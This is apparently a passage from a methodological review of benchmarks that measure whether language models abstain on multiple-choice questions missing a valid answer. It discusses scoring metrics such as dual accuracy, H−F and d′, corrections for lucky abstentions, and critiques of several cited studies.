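Models sometimes made an invalid choice instead of abstaining when the correct answer was removed, even on items they had solved reliably. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate with the full list of options, but with the correct answer removed, Claude made invalid choices on 19.4% of its stably solved items and Gemini on 13.6%. These rates are only loosely comparable because each model has its own set of stably solved items.

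Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate of invalid choices, but this makes it look better than it is. It stably solved only 75.8% of the items. On the version without the answer, about 23% of its responses were also unusable, mostly because they were incomplete, and the abstention rates exclude those responses.

Besides removing the valid answer, the second version adds the option to ABSTAIN. A model that abstains whenever it can would therefore pass every pair whose first version it had solved. The study can't measure how often models abstain when a valid answer is available, so its high abstention rates are weaker evidence of judgement than they look. The cases where a model chose an invalid answer are more informative, because neither a habit of abstaining nor ignorance explains them.

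Some models made far fewer invalid choices when the prompt asked for an explanation. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made invalid choices on 69.5% of stably solved items when asked for only an answer, and on 13.6% when also asked for an explanation. GPT-5-mini's rate hardly changed, at 13.4% without an explanation and 12.8% with one.

### When abstaining earns more points

The study says that abstaining maximises utility, meaning the expected score. That is true for someone who knows that no option is valid, because every choice then loses a point, but the model does not know this in advance. Under the penalty rule, choosing an option with probability p of being valid earns 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which beats abstaining whenever p is above 20%. The prompt also lets the model believe that a right answer is there, since the researchers kept the 4-point reward to avoid revealing the deletion.

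Two of GPT-5-mini's responses show how such a belief could arise. On one item, it calculated the sum of a series as about 1.58198. The option 1.581 had been removed, so it picked 1.618 as the closest. On another, it calculated the answer as 3 and noted that 3 was not listed. It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6". Both calculated values were correct, but the model assumed that each item had an intended answer among the options and tried to guess it. Exam questions do contain mistakes, so a model could reasonably give 6 more than a 20% chance of matching the key.

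However, the penalty experiments suggest that few invalid choices came from weighing expected scores. The researchers also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2, which put the break-even probability at 11% and 33%, respectively. For each of the six models tested, the rate of invalid choices on stably solved items varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points across the penalties. If the models had been comparing expected scores, the higher penalty should have discouraged more of these choices, unless their estimates of p almost never fell between 11% and 33%.

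The wording of the instruction made much more difference. The researchers compared three versions, all with the same +4/−1/0 scoring, and measured invalid choices on stably solved items, in percent:

| Instruction | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3.0-Flash | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose whatever maximises the expected score | 23.5 | 31.2 | 75.7 |
| Abstain if unsure | 21.5 | 32.5 | 65.0 |
| Abstain if none of the choices is correct | 12.8 | 9.1 | 45.5 |

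The first instruction calls for exactly the calculation above, so invalid choices under it are the hardest to call mistakes. The second, to abstain if unsure, may not help a model that is certain of its answer, even when that answer isn't listed. The third explicitly covers the case where no listed option is correct, so a model that calculates 1.58198 and still picks 1.618 has disobeyed it, whatever its estimate of the expected score.

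### Allowing abstention in both versions

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* avoids the difference in prompts by listing "I abstain from answering" in both versions. It also keeps the number of options at five by replacing the right answer with a fourth distractor in the version without a valid answer. Eight models answered both versions of 194 questions three times each, giving 9,312 responses.

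| Model | F, answer listed (%) | H, answer replaced (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 3.9 (0.6 to 7.4) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.4) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 10.8 (5.7 to 16.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 6.2 (0.9 to 11.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 2.5 (−1.7 to 6.9) |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 11.1 (5.7 to 16.6) |
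| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 (0.3 to 3.3) |

A fixed habit of abstaining raises the abstention rate equally on answerable and unanswerable items, so the difference between the two rates stays at 0. The average difference was only 5.05 points. After a correction for testing eight models at once, only Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra showed a statistically significant change. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 51% of the unanswerable items, but given its rate on the answerable items (first column), nearly all of that abstention could be habit or general uncertainty rather than judgement.

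The differences are small partly because the questions are obscure, and a model that has never learned a finding cannot detect that it is missing from the options. By a rough estimate from the published rates, ChatGPT Astra picked the right answer on about 34% of the items that listed it. It attempted only 37% of those items, so roughly nine in ten of its attempts were right, and many of its false abstentions may have been justified because it had not learned the answer.

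ChatGPT 5.6 Sol's low abstention rate is harder to excuse. By the same estimate, the model picked the right answer on more than half of the items when that answer was available, yet it abstained on only 2.1% after the replacement. Some of its correct answers would have been guesses, but probably not nearly all.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* creates unanswerable questions by a different method, called answer pooling. In the main abstention test, the researchers took five questions about one passage from QuALITY, a reading test, put all 20 of their options into a single list, and then deleted the right answers to two of the questions. The model had to match each question to an option or reply "none", without being told how often "none" applied. H is measured on the two questions whose answers were deleted, and F on the other three.

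Most models rarely declined to answer. Seven of the eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) picked an option for 87% or more of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had an H of 83.3% and an F of 20.3%. Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the questions that kept their answers (75.0% and 75.3%), but their H scores were 72.2% and 30.2%, respectively. All the models answered directly, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these results may understate what they can do.

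The researchers presented the same questions to the models as ordinary multiple-choice items with a printed "none" option. For Qwen3-32B, this raised H from 0.7% to 47.8% and F from 0% to 10.9%. F rose for ten of the eleven models, but H rose by more than F for all eleven, so the models became better at telling the two kinds of question apart as well as more likely to abstain. Part of the gain may come from handling one question at a time.

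The study also scores whole groups, which is stricter than dual accuracy. A group counts as correct only if the model matches all three remaining answers and declines to answer the other two questions. With answers missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 30.0% of groups correct, and five of the eleven models got none correct. When no answers were missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 68.3% correct.

Models that take images have similar trouble. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested them on pictures of similar-looking things, such as bird species and dog breeds. One version of the test added "none of the above" to four options that included the right one. The other removed the right option, leaving three distractors and "none of the above". When the options described the animals without naming them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B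 abstained on 3.2% of the bird questions with no right option, and InternVL_2.5-8B on 17.7%. With the right option present, adding "none of the above" reduced InternVL's accuracy on birds from 61.4% to 55.7%. The paper reports the two versions separately, so its results do not give a dual accuracy.

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* pairs each question that has a valid answer with a version that has none. Its test, MM-UPD, builds these pairs from MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about images. The unanswerable version lacks the right option in 820 pairs, has the options of a randomly chosen question in 919, and has a question that does not fit the image in 356.

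Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used MM-UPD to test ways of making LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a small image model, abstain more appropriately. Their own method, called steering, adjusts the model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. Here are some of their results on the pairs with a missing answer, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy, answer listed | Abstention, answer missing | Dual accuracy |
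|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 81.1 | 32.3 | 24.6 |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 75.7 | 56.1 | 37.7 |
| Rejecting answers with a low probability | 61.6 | 78.7 | 41.3 |
| Steering | 80.4 | 40.9 | 30.2 |

When the unmodified model answered the first version of a question correctly, it abstained on the second less than a third of the time. Rejecting low-probability answers gave the best dual accuracy of these four methods, but lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points when the correct answer was listed. Dual accuracy penalizes abstaining when there is a valid answer as much as choosing an answer when there is none, which may not suit every use of a model.

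Some other figures in Hasanov and colleagues' paper are inconsistent with each other. On the pairs with another question's options, the unmodified model scored 78.8% on the first version and 65.3% on the second. These scores imply that it succeeded on both versions of at least 44.1% of the pairs, but the paper reports a dual accuracy of 37.2%. The three figures probably come from different sets of pairs or different scoring rules.

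### When a right answer survives the deletion

All these scores rely on the second version having no valid option. Deleting the keyed answer does not ensure this, because another option may be equivalent to it. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The key is "1:04", but another option, "15:60", is the same ratio. If "1:04" is deleted, a model that picks "15:60" is right, but the test would count its choice as invalid.

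A mistake in the original key causes the same problem. If the key wrongly marks 10:30 as the answer to the item that states the speed, deleting the keyed option leaves the correct answer, 11:00, in the list. A model that chooses 11:00 then loses credit, while one that always abstains gains it.

For *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini to solve each item and check for errors in the answer key or more than one right option, then reviewed the suspect items themselves. They excluded 119 of the 1,237 mathematics items, 47 for errors in the key and 72 because another option might be right. They excluded 60 of the 400 MMLU questions, a higher share, which is unsurprising because the answers are less clear-cut than in mathematics.

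The excluded items had raised the measured rates of invalid choices by more than their number would suggest. Calculated from the rates before and after filtering, GPT-5-mini's rate of picking an option was about 75% on the excluded mathematics items, compared with 14.4% on the remaining ones. Many of its picks on the excluded items were probably defensible. Filtering lowered its rate of invalid choices on stably solved items from 15.7% to 12.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 23.0% to 19.4%.

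Some faulty items may remain, since the researchers reviewed only candidates from the screening. Even a few could account for a noticeable part of a rate as low as Gemini-3.0-Flash's (about 9%), but they could not plausibly explain GPT-4.1-nano's 45.5%.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tries to prevent the problem when the items are written. A language model proposes distractors, and a separate check keeps one only if evidence in the source paper contradicts it for the place, time and conditions in the question. The check rejects distractors that the paper simply doesn't mention, because they could still be true. However, no Arctic scientist reviewed the items, and the error rate is unknown. Any distractors that are actually right would lower H and narrow its gap with F.

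Pooling adds the options of four other questions to each question, which creates more chances for a second right answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* gave three models the passage, the pooled options and the right answer, and asked whether any other option was also fully correct. At least two models named one for 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%). It was the answer to another question in the group in 36 cases and one of the wrong options in 77.

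The study's main results include the flagged questions, but the main comparison changes little without them. The rates of invalid choices for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differ by 42 percentage points across all groups and by 44 points in the groups with no flagged question. The check is not fully independent, because the three screening models are also among the eleven models the study tests. It also looks only for fully correct options, so arguably correct ones can remain.

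### Abstaining because the options look weak

A passed pair shows that the model's choice changed when the right answer was removed, but not why. A model can pass the train pair by calculating that the train arrives at 11:00. It can also pass without calculating the arrival time, by picking 11:00 because it looks the most plausible and abstaining when none of the remaining times looks plausible enough.

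The image studies suggest that abstaining is much easier when the distractors are weak. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL_2.5-8B on dog items with the right answer removed. Both models abstained on essentially all items when the distractors came from unrelated subjects. When the distractors described similar breeds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on only 3.8% and InternVL_2.5-8B on 33.5%. A model can reject descriptions of unrelated subjects without identifying the dog's breed, so passing a pair with such distractors is little evidence that it can identify the missing answer.

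Hasanov and colleagues found the same pattern in the unmodified model they tested. It abstained on 65.3% of items whose options came from another question, but on only 32.3% of items where just the correct option had been removed. They describe the second task as closer to checking a set of options than to recognising an unanswerable question.

Some models still choose an answer when the options are absurd. Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers in their addition problems with nouns such as "chair" and "apple". Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused, but GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku picked a noun, perhaps because the prompt required A or B.

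The layout of the items can also reveal that the right answer was deleted. In the penalty-framed study, the list shrinks from ten options to nine. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' test, "none of the above" is option E when the right answer is present and option D when it is missing, so a model's preference for a letter could affect the result. Replacing the answer and shuffling the options, as in the Arctic test, removes both clues, but a model may still abstain because the new distractor is less convincing than the answer it replaced.

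A model may also abstain because of something other than the options. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the pictures but left the right answer in the list, InternVL_2.5-8B chose "none of the above" 85–97% of the time, far more often than it did on clear pictures with the right answer removed. "None of the above" was false on the blurred items, although declining to identify a blurred bird is sensible. The model's choice seems to have depended more on picture quality than on the listed options.

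## Correcting for guesses and for a habit of abstaining

A lucky abstention can come from a blind guess or from a habit of abstaining. If there are five options and the correct answer is "cannot be determined", a blind guess is correct on one in five unanswerable items. A habit can produce many more lucky abstentions, since a model that chooses "cannot be determined" half the time, whatever the question, is correct on half of these items.

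The next table gives the average scores of four models that ignore whether an item is answerable. Half the items are unanswerable, and each item has five options. The last column shows the share of pairs passed.

| Behaviour | H | F | Answer accuracy | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a letter at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Abstains half the time at random, otherwise guesses a time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
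| Abstains half the time at random, otherwise gives the right answer if there is one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always abstains | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

H − F is the only measure that is 0 in every row, and it averages 0 for any model that ignores the content of the items. A model that can answer every question correctly but abstains at random can reach a dual accuracy of 25%, so a result at that level needs to be checked against F. In the steering tests, the unmodified LLaVA model had a dual accuracy of 24.6%. It answered 81.1% of the first versions correctly, so its F was at most 18.9%. Its H was 32.3%, at least 13 points higher, so it had some ability to tell the two versions apart.

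A prompt can create a habit of abstaining. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on logic items, half of which had "Unknown" as the correct answer. When the prompt suggested a label, GPT-3.5-turbo got 100% of the "Unknown" items right and 0% of the others. When the prompt included worked examples instead, it got 0.63% of the "Unknown" items right and 99.38% of the others. Its answer accuracy was 50% with both prompts.

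### Estimating the share of lucky abstentions

Suppose a model detects the defect in a share d of unanswerable items and always abstains on those. On the rest it abstains at its habitual rate g. Its correct-abstention rate is then

H = d + (1 − d)g.

A test measures H, but not d or g. If every abstention on an answerable item comes from the same habit, F can stand in for g, which gives

d = (H − F) / (1 − F).

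The lucky part of H is (1 − d)F, and dividing it by H gives the share of correct abstentions that were lucky.

| H | F | Estimated d | Lucky share of correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 58% |

Both models abstain on 80 of 100 unanswerable items. The model with the lower F detects the defect in about 71 items and abstains by habit on 9 of the other 29. The model with the higher F detects the defect in about 33 and abstains by habit on 47 of the other 67.

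The formula estimates how many abstentions were lucky, but not which ones. Corrections for guessing in human exams have the same limit. Otoyo and Bush (2018), in *Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests*, point out that deducting marks for wrong answers offsets the average gain from guessing without making the scores more reliable. Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. With 100 items of each kind, an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.70 give a gap of 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the model may be unable to tell the two kinds apart.

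### Why F can understate the habit

The assumption most likely to fail is that F equals g. On an answerable item, a model may recognise the right answer and pick it at once, so its habit of abstaining never comes into play. An unanswerable item has no right answer to recognise. If the model recognises the answer to a share r of the answerable items, then F = (1 − r)g, and the true habitual rate is F/(1 − r). The effect on the estimate can be very large, as these figures for H = 0.80 and F = 0.30 show:

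| Answers recognised, r | Habitual rate, g | Defects detected, d | Lucky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.625 | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row the model detects no defects, yet H exceeds F by 50 points. It abstains 80% of the time when no option looks familiar, which is the case for every unanswerable item but only 37.5% of answerable ones. Its choice to abstain depends on the options, so it isn't purely lucky, but the model abstains because it fails to recognise an answer, not because it has established that no option is valid.

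Accuracy on the answerable items is a rough upper bound on r, since it includes both recognised answers and lucky guesses. Readers cannot make this adjustment if a study reports only H and F.

The estimate of d can also be too low. If a model misreads a sound question as defective and abstains, that abstention raises F even though it did not come from habit. A model may also detect a defect and answer anyway, as the Qwen3 model in Gu and colleagues' study often did, so the estimate of d covers only detection that leads to abstention. The habitual rate may also differ between the two groups of items if the items in one group are longer or harder, which is a reason to take F from paired items.

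### Sensitivity and criterion

A model's evidence that an item has no valid answer may also vary in strength, rather than being either present or absent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, allows for this. It assumes that the model abstains when the evidence is stronger than a cut-off called the criterion. In the equal-variance version, the strengths for answerable and unanswerable items follow two bell curves with the same spread, but the curve for unanswerable items has a higher centre. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version for a memory test in which people judge whether they have seen an item before.

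The distance between the two centres, in units of the spread, is the sensitivity d′ (read "d-prime", and unrelated to the d above). The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models act, gives the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The model needs strong evidence before abstaining if c is positive, and abstains readily if c is negative. With H = 0.80, lowering F from 0.70 to 0.30 raises d′ from 0.32 to 1.37.

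The measures can rank models differently. The next table gives their values for four models from the Arctic science test, calculated from the H and F in the previous section.

| Model | H − F (points) | Estimated d | Lucky share | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 11.1 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.31 | −0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 90% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
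| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 1.9 | 0.02 | 9% | 0.84 | 2.46 |

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol has the highest d′ and the smallest lucky share, although it made an invalid choice on nearly 98% of the unanswerable items. Its d′ depends on very few responses. An F of 0.2% is about one abstention in 582 responses, and two more such abstentions would have cut d′ to roughly 0.5. For the other three models, d′ and H − F give the same ranking. ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have nearly equal sensitivity, and Astra's much higher abstention rate comes mainly from its lower criterion.

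A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes z infinite. To avoid this, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that judges damage to buildings, adds 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to each total. A model that abstains on all of 100 unanswerable items then gets z(100.5/101), or about 2.6. If it abstains on all of 1,000, it gets about 3.3, so d′ partly depends on the length of the test. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when every model has a hit rate near 1, differences in d′ reflect only their false alarms.

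*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies d′ and the criterion to agents (models that carry out tasks), counting an abstention as a hit when the agent should not act. Six open-weight models had similar d′ values, between 1.27 and 1.44. Google's models had high criteria, so they leaned towards acting, while Anthropic's were close to neutral.

### How the mix of items changes abstention precision

Abstention precision, unlike H and F, changes with u, the share of items that are unanswerable. It equals

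uH / [uH + (1 − u)F].

| Unanswerable items | H = 0.80, F = 0.30 | H = 0.80, F = 0.70 | Any model with H = F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column is the chance level. When 90% of the items are unanswerable, a precision of 0.90 requires no judgement whatsoever.

### Repeated runs and shuffled options

Running the same item several times reveals choices that depend on chance. A model that picks at random from five options, one of which is to abstain, will abstain in all three runs on only 0.8% of items. One that abstains at random half the time will do so on 12.5%. Otoyo and Bush mention that people can similarly take a test twice and have their scores averaged. Repetition is informative only if the model's responses can vary, so it doesn't help under a setting that always produces the most probable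 reply.

A model can still abstain consistently out of habit. If "cannot be determined" is always option E, a model that always picks E will abstain in every run. Shuffling the options lowers this model's H and F to about 20% each. The tester should also compare choices item by item, because a model can keep the same overall abstention rate while abstaining on different items after each shuffle.

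### Making the model answer anyway

In H, F and d′, every abstention on an answerable item counts as a mistake, even when the model does not know the answer. A forced-answer test can check these abstentions. The tester asks the declined answerable items again without an abstention option and measures the model's accuracy, P. If a wrong answer loses L points, abstaining was the better policy for these items as a group when P is below the answering threshold, L/(1 + L).

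Whether a model abstains too often depends partly on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model declines 100 four-option items and gets 30 of them right when it has to answer. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, those answers would have scored 30 − 70 = −40, so abstaining was better. With a penalty of 1/3 point, they would have scored about +7, so answering would have been slightly better.

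It also helps to compare P with the model's accuracy on the items it chose to answer. If P is 30% and that accuracy is 80%, the model abstained mainly where it was weak. If both are 30%, its abstentions had nothing to do with its ability.

With k options, a simple model of knowledge and guessing turns P into an estimate of the share of declined items whose answers the model knew:

(P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

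With two options, the formula becomes 2P − 1. It assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that can only rule out one of four options and guesses among the rest gets 33% right. The formula converts this into a known share of 11%, though the model knew none of the answers.

A forced-answer test cannot assess abstentions on unanswerable items, because those items have no correct option. The result also depends on the second prompt, which may give the model new information or encourage it to try harder.

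### Does an "Unknown" option itself cause abstention?

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined several of these checks in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three models 1,000 answerable logic questions about whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of statements. Half came from FLD, a computer-generated set, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote.

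Adding "Unknown" as a third label ("Uncertain" for FOLIO) lowered average accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the items. GPT-5.4-nano was the most extreme case. On FLD, its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%, and it abstained on 69.4% of the items. On four-option exam questions, the same models chose an added "Unknown" option at most 7.4% of the time, and average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

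The wording of the extra label had little effect. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" gave much the same results as "Unknown", and even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that having an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option means.

Their prompts do not support so strong a claim. When they added the third label, they also changed the instruction, which had asked whether the conclusion was true or false, to ask whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". They kept that instruction when they replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular". A model that judged the conclusion undetermined then had only one label left for its verdict, and in one reply the model describes "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. They did not change the instruction for the exam questions when they added "Unknown",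 which may explain part of the difference between the two formats. The experiment does show that a prompt can greatly increase abstention on answerable items.

The models abstained on 85.1% of 600 further logic items for which "Unknown" was the key (H = 0.851), compared with 34.5% of the answerable items (F = 0.345), so they were not abstaining blindly. From these rates, the simple formula gives a d of 0.77 and a lucky share of 9%. Accounting for answers the models recognised could change these estimates drastically. When "Unknown" was available, they got about 59.5% of the answerable items right and about 6% wrong. If lucky guesses were as common as wrong ones, they recognised about 53.5% of the answers, and the lucky share rises to about half. If they recognised all 59.5%, the habitual rate is 0.85, the same as H, and d falls to 0. So when the models did not find an answer, they may have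 chosen "Unknown" equally often whether or not there was one to find.

Repeated runs rule out pure chance as the explanation for abstentions on answerable items. Ling and colleagues took the answerable items on which a model had abstained and ran each three more times. The model abstained all three times on 66.1% of them, compared with the 8.2% expected if it abstained at random at its usual rate. Moving "Unknown" to a different position changed the overall abstention rate by at most 4.1 points. Abstention also increased with the number of steps in the proof, so it depended partly on difficulty. These results count against the simple formula's assumption that the habit of abstaining is the same for every item.

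Ling and colleagues then made the models choose between true and false on the items they had declined. Accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across the models and datasets. The formula 2P − 1 puts the share of these items that the models knew at about 32%. The true share of abstentions caused by the prompt could be lower than this figure, which the paper treats as a strict lower bound. A model that leaned slightly towards the right answer on every item could also score 66% while being sure of none. The models also had a second attempt, with a prompt that told them to pay more attention and that the question "can be reasoned out", which was a strong hint that "Unknown" was wrong.

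By the scoring-rule test, the pooled result favours answering if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, since the threshold is then 50%. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, and abstaining was the better policy on average. The models also had some success in choosing where to abstain, as they were right on about 91% of the items they attempted.

Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because the problem was too difficult for them or because it was objectively unanswerable. The models chose the second reason in 94.6–100% of cases. This answer mostly repeats the original one, since "Unknown" in these items means that the statements do not settle the conclusion. It does show that the abstentions were false claims about the item rather than reports that the models did not know the answer.

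Ling and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that the models often reach the right answer internally before a late stage of processing replaces it with "Unknown". A separate classifier rated the written reasoning on declined items as supporting the right label in 40.6% of cases and the opposite label in 37.4%, which the paper's appendix describes as indistinguishable from an even split. In Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, adding the "Unknown" option raised that option's score mainly in the last eight of 33 layers, and the increase was largest in the version trained to follow instructions. This shows where the prompt takes effect, but not that a right answer was present earlier.

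Some of the "false" abstentions may be defensible. In one FOLIO item, Jack is "either a human or a phone", and other statements imply that he is human. According to the answer key, the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false. That follows only if "either … or" rules out his being both; otherwise, the right answer is "Uncertain". The model names also need careful interpretation, because a partner company hosted the models, and Ling and colleagues report that they performed very differently from the public versions.

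### Medical questions with a fact removed

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an abstention option from that of missing information. It used about 1,000 questions each from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question to remove the fact whose absence would most hinder answering it. The models were then given the complete and incomplete versions, each with and without an abstention option at a random position.

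The abstention rate on complete questions is F. The rate on incomplete questions is only roughly H, because removing a fact does not always make a question unanswerable. These are some of the MedQA results, in percent, for a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no examples:

| Model | Accuracy, complete question, no abstention option | F | Approximate H | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
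| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.8 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 8.6 |
| Phi-4 | 66.8 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.4 | −0.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 71.1% of questions with missing facts, but it abstained nearly as often when nothing was missing. For this model, the simple formula gives a d of 0.28 and a lucky share of 61%. Qwen3-0.6B abstained on about two-fifths of the questions whether or not they were complete. F varies widely between models, which also limits Ling and colleagues' finding that an added option has little effect on exam questions. Their three models chose "Unknown" on only 0.6–2.5% of MedQA items, but an added option can have a very large effect on other models.

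The wording of the prompt moved the criterion more than the sensitivity. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 38.2% of complete questions and 48.9% of incomplete ones. Its d′ was about 0.3 with either prompt, but its criterion was 0.16 without the request and −0.40 with it. (Both prompts told the model to output only an option, so it may not have written out any reasoning.)

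The published figures also allow a rough forced-answer test. Qwen2.5-7B got 52.8% of complete questions right without an abstention option. With the option, it got 27.2% right and declined 60.0%. If its answers to the other questions were the same in both conditions, it got about 43% of the declined questions right when it had to answer, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Because 43% is below the 50% threshold for a one-point penalty, many of these abstentions were reasonable under such a rule, although a fixed key counts them all as false abstentions.

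When the models were given four example questions, the gap between the two abstention rates grew from 3.7 points to 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. Abstaining was never the right answer in the examples for complete questions, but it was right in about a quarter of the pool of examples for incomplete ones. The wider gap may come from this difference in the examples rather than from the missing facts.

The four GPT models never abstained in any condition. They may have a very strong tendency to answer, which the prompt could have encouraged by stating that one option was correct and, in its plain form, asking for the model's best effort. The result could also come from how the study read the answers. GPT-4.1-nano scored 54.0% on complete MedQA questions with the plain prompt but only 25.0% with the step-by-step prompt, which suggests that the scoring may have missed some of its answers.

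Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstention option increases a model's uncertainty far more than removing a fact does. They measure uncertainty by the size of a set of options that should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. But adding an option can automatically enlarge this set. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o-mini's sets contained all five options before the abstention option was added and all six afterward, so the increase of one isn't evidence that the model became more uncertain.

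A higher abstention rate on harder questions would be better evidence that models abstain when they don't know the answer. An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025), found that difficulty made no material difference to overall abstention.

Machcha and colleagues also had people check 49 of the incomplete questions. The reviewers judged abstention appropriate for 38 and thought a clinician could confidently answer the other 11. The Qwen model abstained on 5 of the 38 and 2 of the 11. The researchers report this as a precision of 71% and conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. However, abstention was appropriate for 78% of these questions, so a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 78%. By the reviewers' labels, H was 13% and F was 18%. Seven abstentions are too few to show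 that the model did worse than chance, but they provide no evidence that it did better.

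## Collecting and grading the justification

To tell whether a particular abstention was lucky, a tester has to ask the model for its reason and judge whether the reason is good enough, because corrections for guessing and habit can't settle this. But the way a test asks for a reason can reveal it, and a grader may accept a reason that only sounds right.

### What a sufficient reason contains

On the answer-deleted item, the remaining options are 10:00, 10:30 and 12:00. A model can justify "none of the above" by deriving the answer (120 km at 60 km/h takes two hours, so the train arrives at 11:00) and pointing out that 11:00 isn't listed. It can also refute every option by showing that each would require a speed other than 60 km/h. Refutation works even when the model can't produce the right answer, for example when it can rule out every species listed for a picture of a bird but can't name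 the bird. However, the model has to refute every option, because if it refutes only two of the three times, the train could still arrive at the third.

To justify "cannot be determined" on the speed-missing item, a model should name the missing fact and show that it affects the answer. It can do this by filling in the fact in two ways that give different answers. At 60 km/h the train arrives at 11:00, and at 40 km/h it arrives at 12:00, and both speeds are consistent with the question. Naming a missing fact is not enough, because many missing facts are irrelevant. For example, the question also omits the number of carriages, which doesn't affect the arrival time.

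A model can also give two completions to support a bad reason. For example, a model that abstains because trains are often late could write that a punctual train arrives at 11:00 and a delayed one at 11:20. A grader can catch this by checking whether the reason would also justify abstaining on the version of the item that states the speed, as the remark about delays would.

Other defects require different evidence. If the question gives the speed as both 60 and 80 km/h, the model should cite both statements and show that they conflict. If the question rests on a false premise, such as that a cancelled train ran, the model should identify the premise and explain why it is false.

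A reference text can't verify a model's claim that it doesn't know the answer. An answer key can establish that the speed-stated item has an answer, but not that a particular model can't divide 120 by 60. That evidence has to come from the model's behaviour in repeated runs and forced-answer tests. If a model says it doesn't know but answers 11:00 in nine runs out of ten once the abstention option is removed, its explanation is not credible, however well it describes the difficulty. Ren and colleagues follow this principle by counting "Model Uncertain" as correct only on answerable questions that the tested model fails.

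### Two-tier tests in science education

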